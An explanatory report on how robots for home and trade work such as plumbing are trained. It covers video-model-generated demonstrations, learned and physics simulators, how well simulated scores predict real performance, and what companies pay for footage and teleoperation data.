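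None of these experiments involved making a watertight pipe joint, welding, sanding or plastering. Other groups may have tried these tasks, but the results here don't show how well the methods would work on them. The closest to sanding was RoboSimStudio's simulated sponge, which wiped a marker stripe off a bar. Plaster changes as it dries and a weld pool solidifies within seconds, so a simulator would need to track the material as well as the tool. Weld defects can also be hidden inside the metal, which makes it hard to tell a good weld from a bad one, in simulation or in reality.

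A compression fitting, which seals a pipe when someone tightens a nut over a soft metal ring, looks like a more promising next step. Robots have already managed the alignment and, less reliably, the turning. They still need to start the thread without crossing it, hold a pipe that flexes, and stop at the right tightness. A laboratory could test all of this on a bench, using a pressure gauge to measure success instead of counting rotations.

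## Training data generated by video models

The simulators described so far compute motion from equations, so a simulated thread seizes only if someone has modeled seizing. A video model learns from footage instead. Given a photograph of a kitchen cabinet and an instruction, it can generate a clip of a robot reaching for the valve without anyone measuring the cabinet or modeling its parts. But imitation learning needs robot commands, which the clip doesn't contain. Researchers have found several ways to supply them.

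### From a clip to a demonstration

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, turned generated clips into demonstrations in four steps:

1. They trained a general video model further on recordings of the target robot, which people had steered by teleoperation. The model learned how that robot looks and moves while keeping most of what it had learned from internet video.
2. They gave the model a photograph of a starting scene and a written instruction, and it generated a clip of the robot doing the task.
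3. A second program, an *inverse dynamics model*, estimated the commands. It takes two frames and predicts the movements that lead from one to the other. The researchers trained it on the same real recordings, which include the true commands.
4. They trained a policy on the clips and the estimated commands as if these were real demonstrations.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They then generated 50 clips for each of 14 behaviours not in the recordings, and trained the policy on those clips alone. Average success on the real robot rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. The 11.2% came partly from half credit for steps such as picking up the bottle before pouring. Success after training ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox, with 55% for using a vacuum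 cleaner and 20% for ironing a shirt.

The researchers also photographed ten places where the robot had never worked and generated clips from the photographs. A policy trained only on the laboratory recordings failed at all 13 tasks in those places, while one trained on the clips succeeded 28.5% of the time. That rate is far too low for paid work, but the robot learned to iron, though poorly, without the real demonstrations of the task that co-training needed.

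The method also helped with tasks that conventional simulators handle poorly, such as folding towels, wiping up liquid and using a hammer. With 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task, adding generated clips raised the humanoid's average success rate over four tasks from 37% to 46.4%. But generating the clips took a lot of computing power. One set of 240,000 clips took 54 hours on 1,500 data-centre processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per clip.

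NVIDIA says in its research digest *R²D²* that it used data from this workflow to develop its robot model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, and that manual collection would have taken nearly three months. NVIDIA, which sells the processors, doesn't give the number it used.

### Clips that break the laws of physics

A video model has no built-in rule that solid objects stay solid. To measure how often this matters, *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) had two people check 761 generated robot clips for five faults. The table shows which of the five models tested had the lowest and highest average fault rates.

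| Fault | Cosmos3 Nano, built for robotics | Wan2.2 5B, a general video model |
|---|---|---|
| Object moves before the robot touches it | 19.7% | 80.5% |
| Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | 12.6% | 56.2% |
| Object passes through something solid | 10.5% | 53.1% |
| Rigid part of the robot bends or stretches | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| Rigid object changes shape | 23.7% | 57.6% |

In 95 of the 761 clips, a different robot arm or a human hand performed the task. Bending is the most common fault in the better model, and it is especially harmful to a method like DreamGen's. If the arm stretches on screen, the inverse dynamics model converts the stretch into a movement, and the policy learns a meaningless command.

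Video models follow instructions for a particular robot better after further training on recordings of it. Jang and colleagues found that general video models almost never followed instructions for their humanoid before this training. After training on 100 recordings, their main model showed the requested new behaviour in 74.5% of clips, according to human judges. Models that scored higher on following instructions and physics also tended to produce data that trained better robot policies in a simulated kitchen, so progress in video generation should improve robot data.

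Video models are still weakest at depicting physical contact. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 of them on 300 robot tasks, using an automatic judge trained on more than 12,000 human ratings. All 13 did worst on two criteria: whether the robot's touch causes what the object does, and whether objects fall, rest and collide plausibly. The three best models passed each of these in only 83% to 86% of clips. Seven models, including the six with the highest overall scores, did worst when the camera was on the robot's wrist, the view a plumbing robot would rely on inside a cabinet.

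Software can remove some of the bad clips. RoboProbe tracks the objects and the robot through each clip, reconstructs their shapes in three dimensions and passes suspicious frames to a vision-language model. Given one clip with a certain fault and one without, it ranks the faulty one as more suspicious about 89% of the time on average, compared with 83% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon judging sampled frames alone. It flagged 29.7% of the Cosmos3 Nano clips for objects passing through solids, but people found that fault in only 10.5% of the clips, so about two-thirds or more of the flagged clips were sound. Discarding sound clips wastes computing time but does not harm the policy. Yang and colleagues suggest using the software to screen training data but did not test the effect on a robot.

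Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did test a filter that way in *RoboCurate*. They were concerned that a clip can look right while the estimated commands don't match it. A vision-language model first discards clips in which the arm moves implausibly. The filter then runs the estimated commands on a simulated robot, and a small classifier decides whether the robot's movement matches the clip. The classifier was trained on real recordings paired with either the correct replay or a wrong one.

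The table gives average success on a simulated tabletop benchmark, after pre-training on the data listed and fine-tuning on either 300 or 1,000 demonstrations.

| Pre-training data | 300 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Plus clips made by the DreamGen method | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Plus more varied clips, unfiltered | 22.7% | 34.0% |
| Plus more varied clips, filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% |

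Filtering mattered when demonstrations were scarce but made almost no difference when they were plentiful. On a real humanoid, the full method raised success at a new task from 0% to 25%. The filter checks the robot's movement but not the forces on the object, so it could accept a clip of a wrench turning a cross-threaded nut.

### Known movements, generated pictures

Two newer systems start from a movement whose commands are already known, so they don't have to guess them. They use the video model only to create what the cameras would see.

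*RoboDream* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2026) renders the bare robot performing a recorded movement, then gives a video model that rendering with one picture of the background and one of the objects. The model fills in the scene around the arm. In the main experiment, the movements came from DROID and the pictures from the researchers' own laboratory. A policy trained on 50 real demonstrations averaged 36.3% success on four tasks, such as putting a marker in a bowl. Adding 100 generated demonstrations raised that to 62.5%. Success levelled off a little above 70% at about 200 generated demonstrations, and using 400 barely helped.

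Ye and colleagues suggest that the borrowed movements lack variety or that the generated images still differ from real ones. A plateau also fits the theory of mixed data. Training on 100 generated demonstrations and no real ones produced a success rate of only 15%.

The system also lets an operator mime a task by steering the robot through it with no objects present, and the video model adds the objects afterwards. Collecting 50 mimed demonstrations took 55 minutes, compared with about two hours for 50 real ones, because nobody had to reset the table. The resulting policy averaged 32.5%, close to the 36.3% from real demonstrations. Miming suits fetching and placing, but an operator who turns an imaginary nut feels no resistance, so the recording can't show when to stop.

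*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to produce the robot's movement. A coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra rebuilds the scene from a photograph and writes a program for the task. The program runs in the simulator with the objects in different places, and software discards the failed runs. A video model then repaints the plain simulator footage to look like the real room. The model learned to do this from 1,884 matched pairs of real and simulated video, which an agent produced by rebuilding existing robot recordings in simulation.

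They tested the data on a two-armed robot with three tasks: putting a can on a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. Each figure below is the average for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 over 90 real trials.

| Demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|
| 50 from the plain simulator | 27.8% |
| 50 repainted | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 62.2% |
| 100 repainted | 77.8% |
| 200 repainted | 85.6% |
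| 50 real and 100 repainted | 82.2% |

The first two rows use the same movements, so the 32-point gain comes from the images alone. Fifty repainted demonstrations did about as well as 50 real ones, and 100 repainted ones did clearly better. The researchers did not test 100 real demonstrations, so the 77.8% shows the benefit of getting more data cheaply, not that repainted data is better than real data.

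### When generating becomes cheaper than recording

DemoFoundry's developers estimate about $9 for the agent to plan a task, once, and $0.765 of processor time to render each 30-second demonstration from three cameras. For N demonstrations of one task, each costs

C(N) = 9/N + 0.765

dollars. They put teleoperation at $2.42 per demonstration, based on $290 per usable hour. The costs are equal when 9/N = 2.42 − 0.765, which gives N ≈ 5.4. Five generated demonstrations cost $2.57 each and six cost $2.27 each, so generation is cheaper from the sixth. At 100 demonstrations the totals are $85.50 and $242. If a harder job took ten times as much planning, the break-even count would rise to 55, which is still small.

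The estimate omits the cost of training the video model and setting up the cameras. It also assumes that one generated demonstration is as useful as a real one. That was nearly true for these tasks, but earlier experiments on other tasks needed eight or ten simulated demonstrations to match a real one. If matching a real demonstration takes more than about three repainted ones (2.42 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 3.2), teleoperation is cheaper at any volume. The number needed therefore matters more than the planning cost, and nobody has measured it for tightening a nut.

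Repainting also makes simulated data much more expensive. At 120 demonstrations an hour, rendering costs about $92 per robot hour, compared with $2 to $5 for MolmoBot's conventional simulation. Repainting would waste money on tasks where ordinary simulator images transfer well.

### World models that run like simulators

The systems above produce finished recordings. A learned simulator instead responds to a policy as it acts: the policy issues a command, a video model generates the next images, and the policy reacts to them. (It doesn't choose the movements, unlike the world-action model that Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues trained.)

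*PrimeSim* (2026) describes one of the largest such systems. Its developers trained the small Wan2.2 model, the weaker one in the table of faults, on their 30,110 hours of recordings. The resulting model uses the robot's commands to generate views from three cameras for up to 105 seconds, at about ten frames a second on one data-centre processor. That is close to real time, but far slower than the simulators in which robots learn to walk.

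A learned simulator can adapt to new hardware with little additional training. PrimeSim followed commands for three robots it had not been trained on after 100 to 200 small updates, each using one short stretch of recording. The original video model still failed to do this after 2,000 updates.

The developers trained a policy inside PrimeSim with reinforcement learning, using an image classifier to judge whether each attempt succeeded. After this training, the policy's success rate in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim also ranked eight policies in the same order as LIBERO did. But these tests compare one simulator with another, and the developers say they have not yet shown that PrimeSim can improve a policy on a physical robot.

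There is some evidence from real robots for a different model, WorldSync. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used this learned simulator to improve policies for four real tasks, including stacking cups and putting pens in a holder. Success rates rose on all four and ended 12 to 24 percentage points above those with an earlier learned simulator, Ctrl-World. With 25 trials per task, that is three to six more successes per task. Each task also had 200 to 500 real demonstrations, so the method gets more out of existing recordings but does not replace them.

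Video models also have trouble simulating contact. On a benchmark that checks whether objects respond properly to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping, PrimeSim scored 37.1, while five other models scored 22.4 to 25.0. PrimeSim did much better at not inventing contacts, scoring 85.7. When the model generated clothes-folding in an unfamiliar setting, the cloth drifted further from what the commands should have produced as contact increased.

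### Equations against footage

Engineers can often trace a physics engine's errors to a particular equation or parameter. If real nuts need twice the simulated torque, an engineer can correct the friction value for every simulated nut. A video model has no friction value to change, so its developers have to find more footage and retrain it. But it can simulate towels, spills and hammers without anyone writing equations for them.

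The quality of training data generated by video models depends on what people have filmed. People film flowers being watered far more often than the back of a shut-off valve or the pipes behind plaster. Video of tradespeople at work could fill in the visible part of these jobs but not the forces, so a video model can learn that a wrench stops without learning why. PrimeSim's inputs also leave out force. They reduce every gripper command to open or closed, so the model receives the same input for a gentle squeeze and a crushing one.

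For a pipe fitting, DemoFoundry's approach seems the most promising. A physics engine computes the tightening, and a video model adds rust, grime and bad light. The approach would still depend on measured torques, because the video model changes how the simulated movement looks without correcting errors in it.

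## Whether a simulator's score predicts real performance

Simulation could speed up progress even on jobs that robots can't yet learn there. A team that trains a policy on real recordings still has to test whether each new version is better than the last, and that takes far more real trials than most laboratories run. If simulated scores predicted real ones, the team could do much of that testing in simulation.

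### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose one policy closes real valves in 80% of attempts and a newer one in 85%. To show the difference reliably, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good policies and a 20% risk of missing a real one. For 80% and 85%, n is about 900, so the comparison takes 1,800 trials. Larger gaps are easier to detect. For 60% against 70%, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per policy.

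Published experiments rarely include enough real trials to compare methods reliably. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 that report the number of real trials behind each result, the median is 15. According to the survey, even 20 trials per method can't reliably separate two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

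Real trials are also slow. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested four types of policy on a low-cost arm that had to put a ball in a basket within 30 seconds. The 1,340 trials took 17 days. At that pace, 1,800 trials would take about 23 days, although the arm would be working for at most 15 hours. If each attempt to replace a valve took 40 minutes, 1,800 attempts would take 1,200 robot hours, or 150 eight-hour days, not counting the time to refit the old valve.

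Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) recommends testing both robots on the same set-ups, so that neither gets easier ones by luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut testing by up to 70% compared with standard methods. Even a 70% cut would leave 540 valve replacements.

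### Measuring agreement

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the scores. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no such relationship. A second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), shows how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

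MMRV = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| · d<sub>ij</sub>

N is the number of policies and R<sub>i</sub> is the real success rate of policy i. The factor d<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 85% and 40% of real trials. If the simulator swaps only the first two, the MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. If it swaps only the last two, the MMRV is 30 points.

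Neither r nor MMRV requires the simulated success rate to match the real one. A simulator whose success rates were all exactly half the real ones would still have an r of 1 and an MMRV of 0, the best possible values.

### From SIMPLER to the 2026 tests

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced the MMRV and SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real data. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until its movements matched recordings. They then tested six saved policies on picking up cans, moving objects next to each other, and opening and closing drawers. SIMPLER's scores correlated strongly with the real-world scores, and the simulator ran about seven times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the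 15 hours of arm movement in the ball example would take about two hours to simulate.

However, the six policies were easy to tell apart. One came from the very beginning of training, and their real-world success rates at picking up a can ranged from 13% to 92%.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, tested newer policies, including several from Physical Intelligence, that were harder to evaluate in existing simulators. Nearly all scored 90% to 95% on the widely used LIBERO benchmark, even though some did well and others badly on real robots. PolaRiS rebuilds the real scene from a short video, using Gaussian splats and a mesh, with less than 20 minutes of human work per scene. The correlation between simulated and real performance was at least 0.81 in each of six scenes.

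The policies first needed brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without it, the correlation between simulated and real performance was too low to rank them. An experiment with one policy suggested that the simulated images were the problem. Simulated physics with real images didn't hurt its performance, while simulated images with real physics cut success by about 25%. The tasks involved moving rigid objects, where physics matters less than in tightening a nut.

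A simulator that predicted real performance well in one study can do poorly in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five newer policies and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of instructions or the objects. SIMPLER's average correlation with real performance fell to 0.40.

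| Test | Policies | Tasks | Real trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, 2024 | 6 | 3 types | Up to 189 per policy | r = 0.92, MMRV 5.6 points |
| PolaRiS, 2025 | 5 | 6 | 120 per policy | r = 0.90 on average |
| SIMPLER, retested in 2026 | 5 | 7 | Up to 45 per policy for each type of change | r = 0.40, MMRV 12.8 points |
| VLA-Arena, 2026 | 5 | 9 | Up to 45 per policy for each type of change | r = 0.73, MMRV 6.0 points |
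| REALM, 2026 | 5 | 9 | Up to 45 per policy for each type of change | r = 0.79, MMRV 3.0 points |
| SO-101 Bench, 2026 | 5 | 4 | 45 per policy | Same ranking, MMRV 0 |

Some of the disagreement in the retest may come from the real trials, since a success rate from 45 trials is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way. Training the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task improved REALM's agreement with the real results, but with 20 demonstrations the simulator became worse at predicting which changes would cause trouble on the real robot.

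The last row comes from *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), which built a digital twin of a low-cost arm and a table of household objects. It tested four vision-language-action models and an agent controlled by a language model in the twin, then on the real arm in a room none of them had trained in. The five systems ranked in the same order in both tests. The real ranking is uncertain, though, because the agent succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials and one vision-language-action model in 24, a difference that could be chance. Allowing for such uncertainty, the true MMRV could be as high as 16.9 points.

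Learned simulators can also score policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight policies, using 100 hours of data-centre processor time. The predictions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) were off by 2.4 points on average. However, an older video model that Jain and colleagues tested often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, and its MMRV was 22 points. Hickok also cites evidence that released models often predict success for attempts that failed. This error would be serious in a plumbing test, where a false pass could mean a leak.

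### Why ranking is easier than predicting a success rate

A simulated score can be split into three parts:

S<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> + b + e<sub>i</sub>

Policy i's simulated score can be written as S<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> + b + e<sub>i</sub>, where R<sub>i</sub> is its real score, b is a bias shared by every policy, and e<sub>i</sub> is the error particular to policy i. If every simulated nut turns too easily, all the scores rise by roughly b and the ranking stays the same. Predicting a policy's real success rate from its simulated score also requires knowing b.

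A simulator's ranking becomes unreliable when the policies have similar real success rates. Suppose the simulator's errors e<sub>i</sub> have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, r is about 0.99. If the real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, r falls to about 0.71. The same simulator would rank a policy with a real success rate of 80% above one with 85% almost a quarter of the time, however many simulated trials it ran. A high correlation across very different policies therefore shows that a simulator can weed out the bad ones, but real trials may still be needed to choose between the good ones.

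The errors may also be larger for contact-rich work. In SIMPLER, changing the mass of a can or the friction of a drawer moved success rates by up to 15 points without spoiling the ranking of policies. But a simulator with rigid pipes and clean threads could fail to show the advantage of a policy that senses force over one that doesn't.

A simulator can overestimate or underestimate real performance. Sato and colleagues' digital twin ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in nearly every case. In an earlier study cited by Abuelsamen, one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. Policies trained on real images can fail in simulation just because the simulated images look different from real ones.

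Policies tend to score too high when they are tested in the simulator they were trained in. Hickok's five policies had success rates 9 to 31 percentage points higher in the digital twin than on the real arm. The simulator has the same errors in testing as in training, so a policy that relies on those errors can still score well. RoboCasa shows a similar pattern, with good scores in simulation and poor scores in the real world.

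Choosing the policy with the best simulated score adds to the problem. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good policies and the simulator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy with the highest score will look about 19 points better than it is, on average, because it has the largest error in its favor. Testing it in a second simulator not used in training would reveal some of this overestimate.

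A small number of real trials can correct the bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines them with many simulated ones. In a simplified example, a policy closes 90% of 1,000 simulated valves. The team also tests it on 50 real valves and simulated copies of them, and it closes 45 of the copies but only 38 of the real valves. The simulator overestimated the success rate on that set by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. Another survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), reports that this method reduces the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. That reduction is useful but much smaller than correlations above 0.9 might suggest, because the method helps only when the simulator predicts which individual attempts will fail.

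### What a test for a trade would need

Household benchmarks mostly ask whether an object ended up in the right place. A useful test for plumbing would have to include faults that seldom occur. If a fault appears in one job in 1,000, a robot has to do about 3,000 jobs to be 95% likely to meet it even once. A simulator can produce the fault on demand, and testers can then weight the results by how often each condition occurs:

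| Condition of the valve | Share of jobs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 95% |
| Seized | 5% | 40% |
| Cracked | 1% | 10% |
| All jobs | 100% | 91% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a test should report each condition separately. The robot scores 91% overall but fails on nine in ten cracked fittings. A simulator can test 100 valves of each kind in 300 trials, whereas a real robot would need about 10,000 jobs to encounter 100 cracked ones.

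Old buildings make it harder to check a simulator. The SIMPLER retest suggests that agreement with one set of policies and scenes may not hold for another, so a simulator that matches a clean laboratory sink may still misrepresent a corroded pipe in a cellar. Researchers would have to run paired tests on old fittings, perhaps salvaged ones bolted to a bench.

A simulator's score also has to count damage. In the real SIMPLER tests, operators stopped one policy after two drawer trials because it might have broken the robot. A simulator can let such a policy continue and record what it would have broken. SO-101 Bench has a basic damage check that fails an attempt if the robot moves a bystander object by more than an inch. A plumbing test would also need to record the force on the pipe, any water that escapes and whether the joint holds under pressure. A test can easily leave out the important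 part of a task. In one PolaRiS task, the robot is told to scrub a frying pan but gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan.

Several 2026 benchmarks cover parts of what a trade test would need:

- **Variety of scenes.** Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim 3.0*, offer more than 100,000 simulated test scenarios. A language model writes the tasks, and a vision-language model judges the attempts from images. They say the results help predict the limits of real performance. The same approach could generate thousands of different cabinets, but a judge that sees only images can't tell whether a nut is tight enough.
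- **Electrical work.** WireCraft, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, is probably the closest to a trade. It covers three kinds of industrial wire and connector tasks, though its wire physics is still uncalibrated.
- **Choosing tools.** *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) has 18 simulated tasks in which a humanoid must pick a suitable tool, sometimes from a set with decoys, and use it. Two standard imitation-learning methods almost never succeeded at the two harder levels. The policies in the real tests had extra training on real demonstrations, so those tests can't show whether the simulated scores predict real ones.

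None of the three includes seized valves, water damage or old buildings. The shares in the valve table would also have to come from records of real repairs, which a simulator can't supply.

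## Where robot companies get their data and what robots do in the trades

A test designer would need the repair histories of real plumbing firms to find out how often valves seize. Companies have started to buy such records, along with footage of people at work. Firms that build robot models run many experiments they never publish, so the data they buy and the jobs they give to robots are evidence of how much they expect to achieve with simulation.

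### Recording tradespeople

HUMXN, the data company that pays for home repairs so it can record them, works in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, published in October 2026, lists plumbing, electrical work, heating, air conditioning, and air duct and carpet cleaning among the free services. HUMXN pays local contractors to do the jobs that qualify, according to Znews' *Nhận sửa điều hòa miễn phí để huấn luyện AI*, a Vietnamese news report.

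The company also wants existing records. HUMXN Research Labs (2026) announced a plan to acquire and license $50 million worth of data from the skilled trades, farms and manufacturers. It is asking for years of service records, repair histories, job-site photographs and training videos, and it pays most for records that document a real problem, the procedure and the outcome. Ten years of such records from one plumbing firm could show how often valves seize or crack, but not how much force the plumber had to use.

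Workers who film their everyday jobs get about $20 per hour of approved footage. At that price, $50 million would buy 2.5 million hours, or a year of full-time work by 1,250 people. Footage from free repairs costs more. If a contractor charges $300 for a two-hour repair, HUMXN pays $150 per hour of footage, so it may offer the repairs partly for publicity.

The $50 million is a target, and HUMXN earns money only when it licenses the data. Znews reports that the company has published neither the number of repairs it has recorded nor any results from training robots on them. The programme is evidence that a data company expects to find buyers for recordings of plumbers, but it is still unknown whether robots can learn anything useful from the recordings.

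### Cameras, gloves and teleoperation centres

Most of the footage that companies buy shows housework. The start-up Shift launched in New York in May 2026 by offering to clean apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps. Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026) reports that Shift's parent company, MicroAGI of Germany, sells the anonymised data to AI labs and keeps some for its own research. Shift's main business is an app that pays people $20 an hour plus bonuses to film their own work. According to Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data*, the app paid more than 10,000 people a total of over $5 million in one quarter. At $20 an hour, $5 million would pay for about 250,000 hours.

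Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a data company in California, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. Each month's video is about 45 times as long as ABC-130K, the largest open collection of teleoperated robot recordings. Arian Sadeghi, who runs Micro1's robotics data business, says that robots will probably need billions of hours. Sadeghi sells the data, so the estimate is not neutral. Micro1 would take about 520 years to collect one billion hours at its current rate, although many other companies are also collecting data.

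Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways collects similar recordings, told Yang that only about half of the footage contractors submit can be used. Ordinary video doesn't record grip or pressure, so some firms add wrist cameras, depth sensors and pressure detectors, according to Jacobs in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*. Others ask people to work in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot.

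Teleoperation is slower but records the robot's own movements. In China, a reporter from Understanding AI watched men in virtual reality headsets steer humanoids as they opened fridges, swept up trash and moved pillows. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, counts more than 70 such "robot schools" there. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the method is expensive because every recording needs a robot and a person to steer it. Potter adds that the operator often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes dexterous work hard to demonstrate, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

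Scale AI, a large data company, reported collecting more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in one year, partly by teleoperation and partly with robots that collect data on their own. Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, reports that the company labels each recording's goal, steps and point of failure.

Davison also describes RH20T, a public collection of more than 110,000 robot sequences that includes force, touch and sound data for tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. Collecting force data on contact-rich work is therefore feasible, but RH20T depends on robots fitted with sensors, while HUMXN records people.

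The footage prices below are what companies pay the person filming and exclude the cost of checking and labelling, while the simulation and teleoperation prices are estimates of what it costs to produce the data.

| One hour of data | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot work with ordinary graphics | $2 to $5 | *MolmoB0T* |
| Footage of everyday work, through Shift | $20 plus bonuses | Cleanfax |
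| Approved footage of trade work | About $20 | HUMXN Research Labs |
| Usable footage of chores, through the staffing company Instawork | About $40 | Jacobs |
| Usable teleoperation | $290 | *DemoFoundry* |

Footage of a plumber costs about as much as footage of someone mopping a floor. One reason may be that the plumber's customer is already paying for the work, so the $20 for the footage is extra income. Footage of rarer skills can cost much more. Davis (2025), in *AI Companies Will Pay to Watch You Cook and Clean. Here's Why*, cites a data executive who put the rate for highly technical tasks, such as handling surgical equipment, at around $150 an hour.

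An hour of teleoperation costs at least 58 times as much as an hour of ordinary simulation. Even footage of people, which contains no robot commands, costs at least four times as much per hour as simulation. Companies that buy real recordings must expect them to add something that simulation does not.

### How much of the training data is simulated

Some developers of large robot models publish the share of their training data that is simulated, which is more direct evidence than the price.

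| Model | Hours of training data | Share from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, from Generalist | Over 500,000 | None in pre-training |
| GigaBrain-0.7, from GigaAI | Over 37,000 | About 4% from physics simulators, and another 11% generated in other ways |
| PrimeSim | 30,110 | 16% by its developers' count, possibly 29% |

Generalist pre-trained GEN-1 on recordings of people wearing its devices, without robot data or a large simulated dataset, then used about one hour of robot data for each task. One task was servicing robot vacuum cleaners. An earlier version of the model succeeded 2% of the time without pre-training and 50% with it, while GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time. Recordings of people can therefore greatly improve a robot's performance on a bench task without simulation. Generalist says that not every task it has tried reaches 99%, and it has not published a comparison that adds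 simulated data, so simulation might still have helped.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the company's next model, which attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten simple tasks, such as opening jars and zips. The demonstration can come from a simulator, even though the pre-training data contained no simulation. Generalist gives no separate success rate for simulated demonstrations.

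For a plumbing robot, this could mean simulating one example of an unusual fitting instead of thousands. The example would show the robot which movement to make, but the model would need to have learned from real experience what a tightening nut feels like.

The dataset in the second row comes from *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Software produced 5,607 of its hours, but only 1,454 of those came from physics simulation. Cost alone can't explain the small number. InternData-A1, the simulated dataset that matched a company's real data in pre-training, was made with eight consumer graphics cards. Those cards would produce 1,454 hours in a week and 37,000 in about six months. More simulated hours may have added little, or the team may not have wanted to build the scenes and scripts needed to keep them varied.

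Ye and colleagues also describe larger collections that rely on real recordings. Xiaomi pre-trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. LingBot-VLA 2.0 used about 60,000 hours from various robots and from cameras that people wore.

*PrimeSim* classifies 84% of its hours of data as real. These include 9,540 hours of its developers' own teleoperation, mostly household work such as laundry and tidying. They also include 4,000 hours of InternData-A1, which the paper that introduced it describes as simulated. If those 4,000 hours are simulated, the real share falls to about 71%.

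Physical Intelligence does not say how many hours of data it used to train its model π0.7. The overview of the training data in *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, lists robot demonstrations, recordings of robots working on their own, first-person video of people, and images and text from the web. It does not list simulation. The recordings of robots working on their own include failures, which people label so the model can learn from them without copying them.

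### The companies that rely more on simulation

Skild AI is the clearest exception. Skild AI (2026) says it pre-trains its model on internet video of people and large-scale simulation, then fine-tunes it with small amounts of real robot data. It describes the simulation as "millennia of experience", but that description doesn't show how much the model learns from simulation and how much from video.

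Skild AI doesn't expect simulation alone to be enough. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told The Robot Report that there is "no golden path" and that companies have to combine every source of data because each makes up for the weaknesses of another. According to NVIDIA, Skild also trains on teleoperation data and, where customers permit it, data from working robots. Skild calls robotics data scarce and expensive in its introduction to S1, a model that can learn a new task from a video.

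Figure seems to train its robots differently for walking and for handwork, which matches the experimental results. It trains them to walk in simulation, but for handwork, Exame reports, it pays people to fold laundry and wash dishes. *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, by the investment research firm Sacra, says that a partnership with the property company Brookfield gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes.

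Most of the specialists Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than Pathak or Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the MolmoBot project. Some of these specialists work for companies that sell real data, but the mixtures of data used in training also support their view.

### How to read the spending

Buying real data doesn't prove that a company expects simulation to fail, because the purchase also works as insurance. Suppose the recordings cost C, the chance that simulation alone falls short is q, and being caught without real data would cost the company L. Buying the recordings is worthwhile if

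C < q × L

If the recordings cost $10 million and a year's delay would cost $200 million, a company should buy them even if it is 94% sure that simulation will be enough. A company with a lot of investment capital and several rivals has a large L, so its spending is weak evidence about q.

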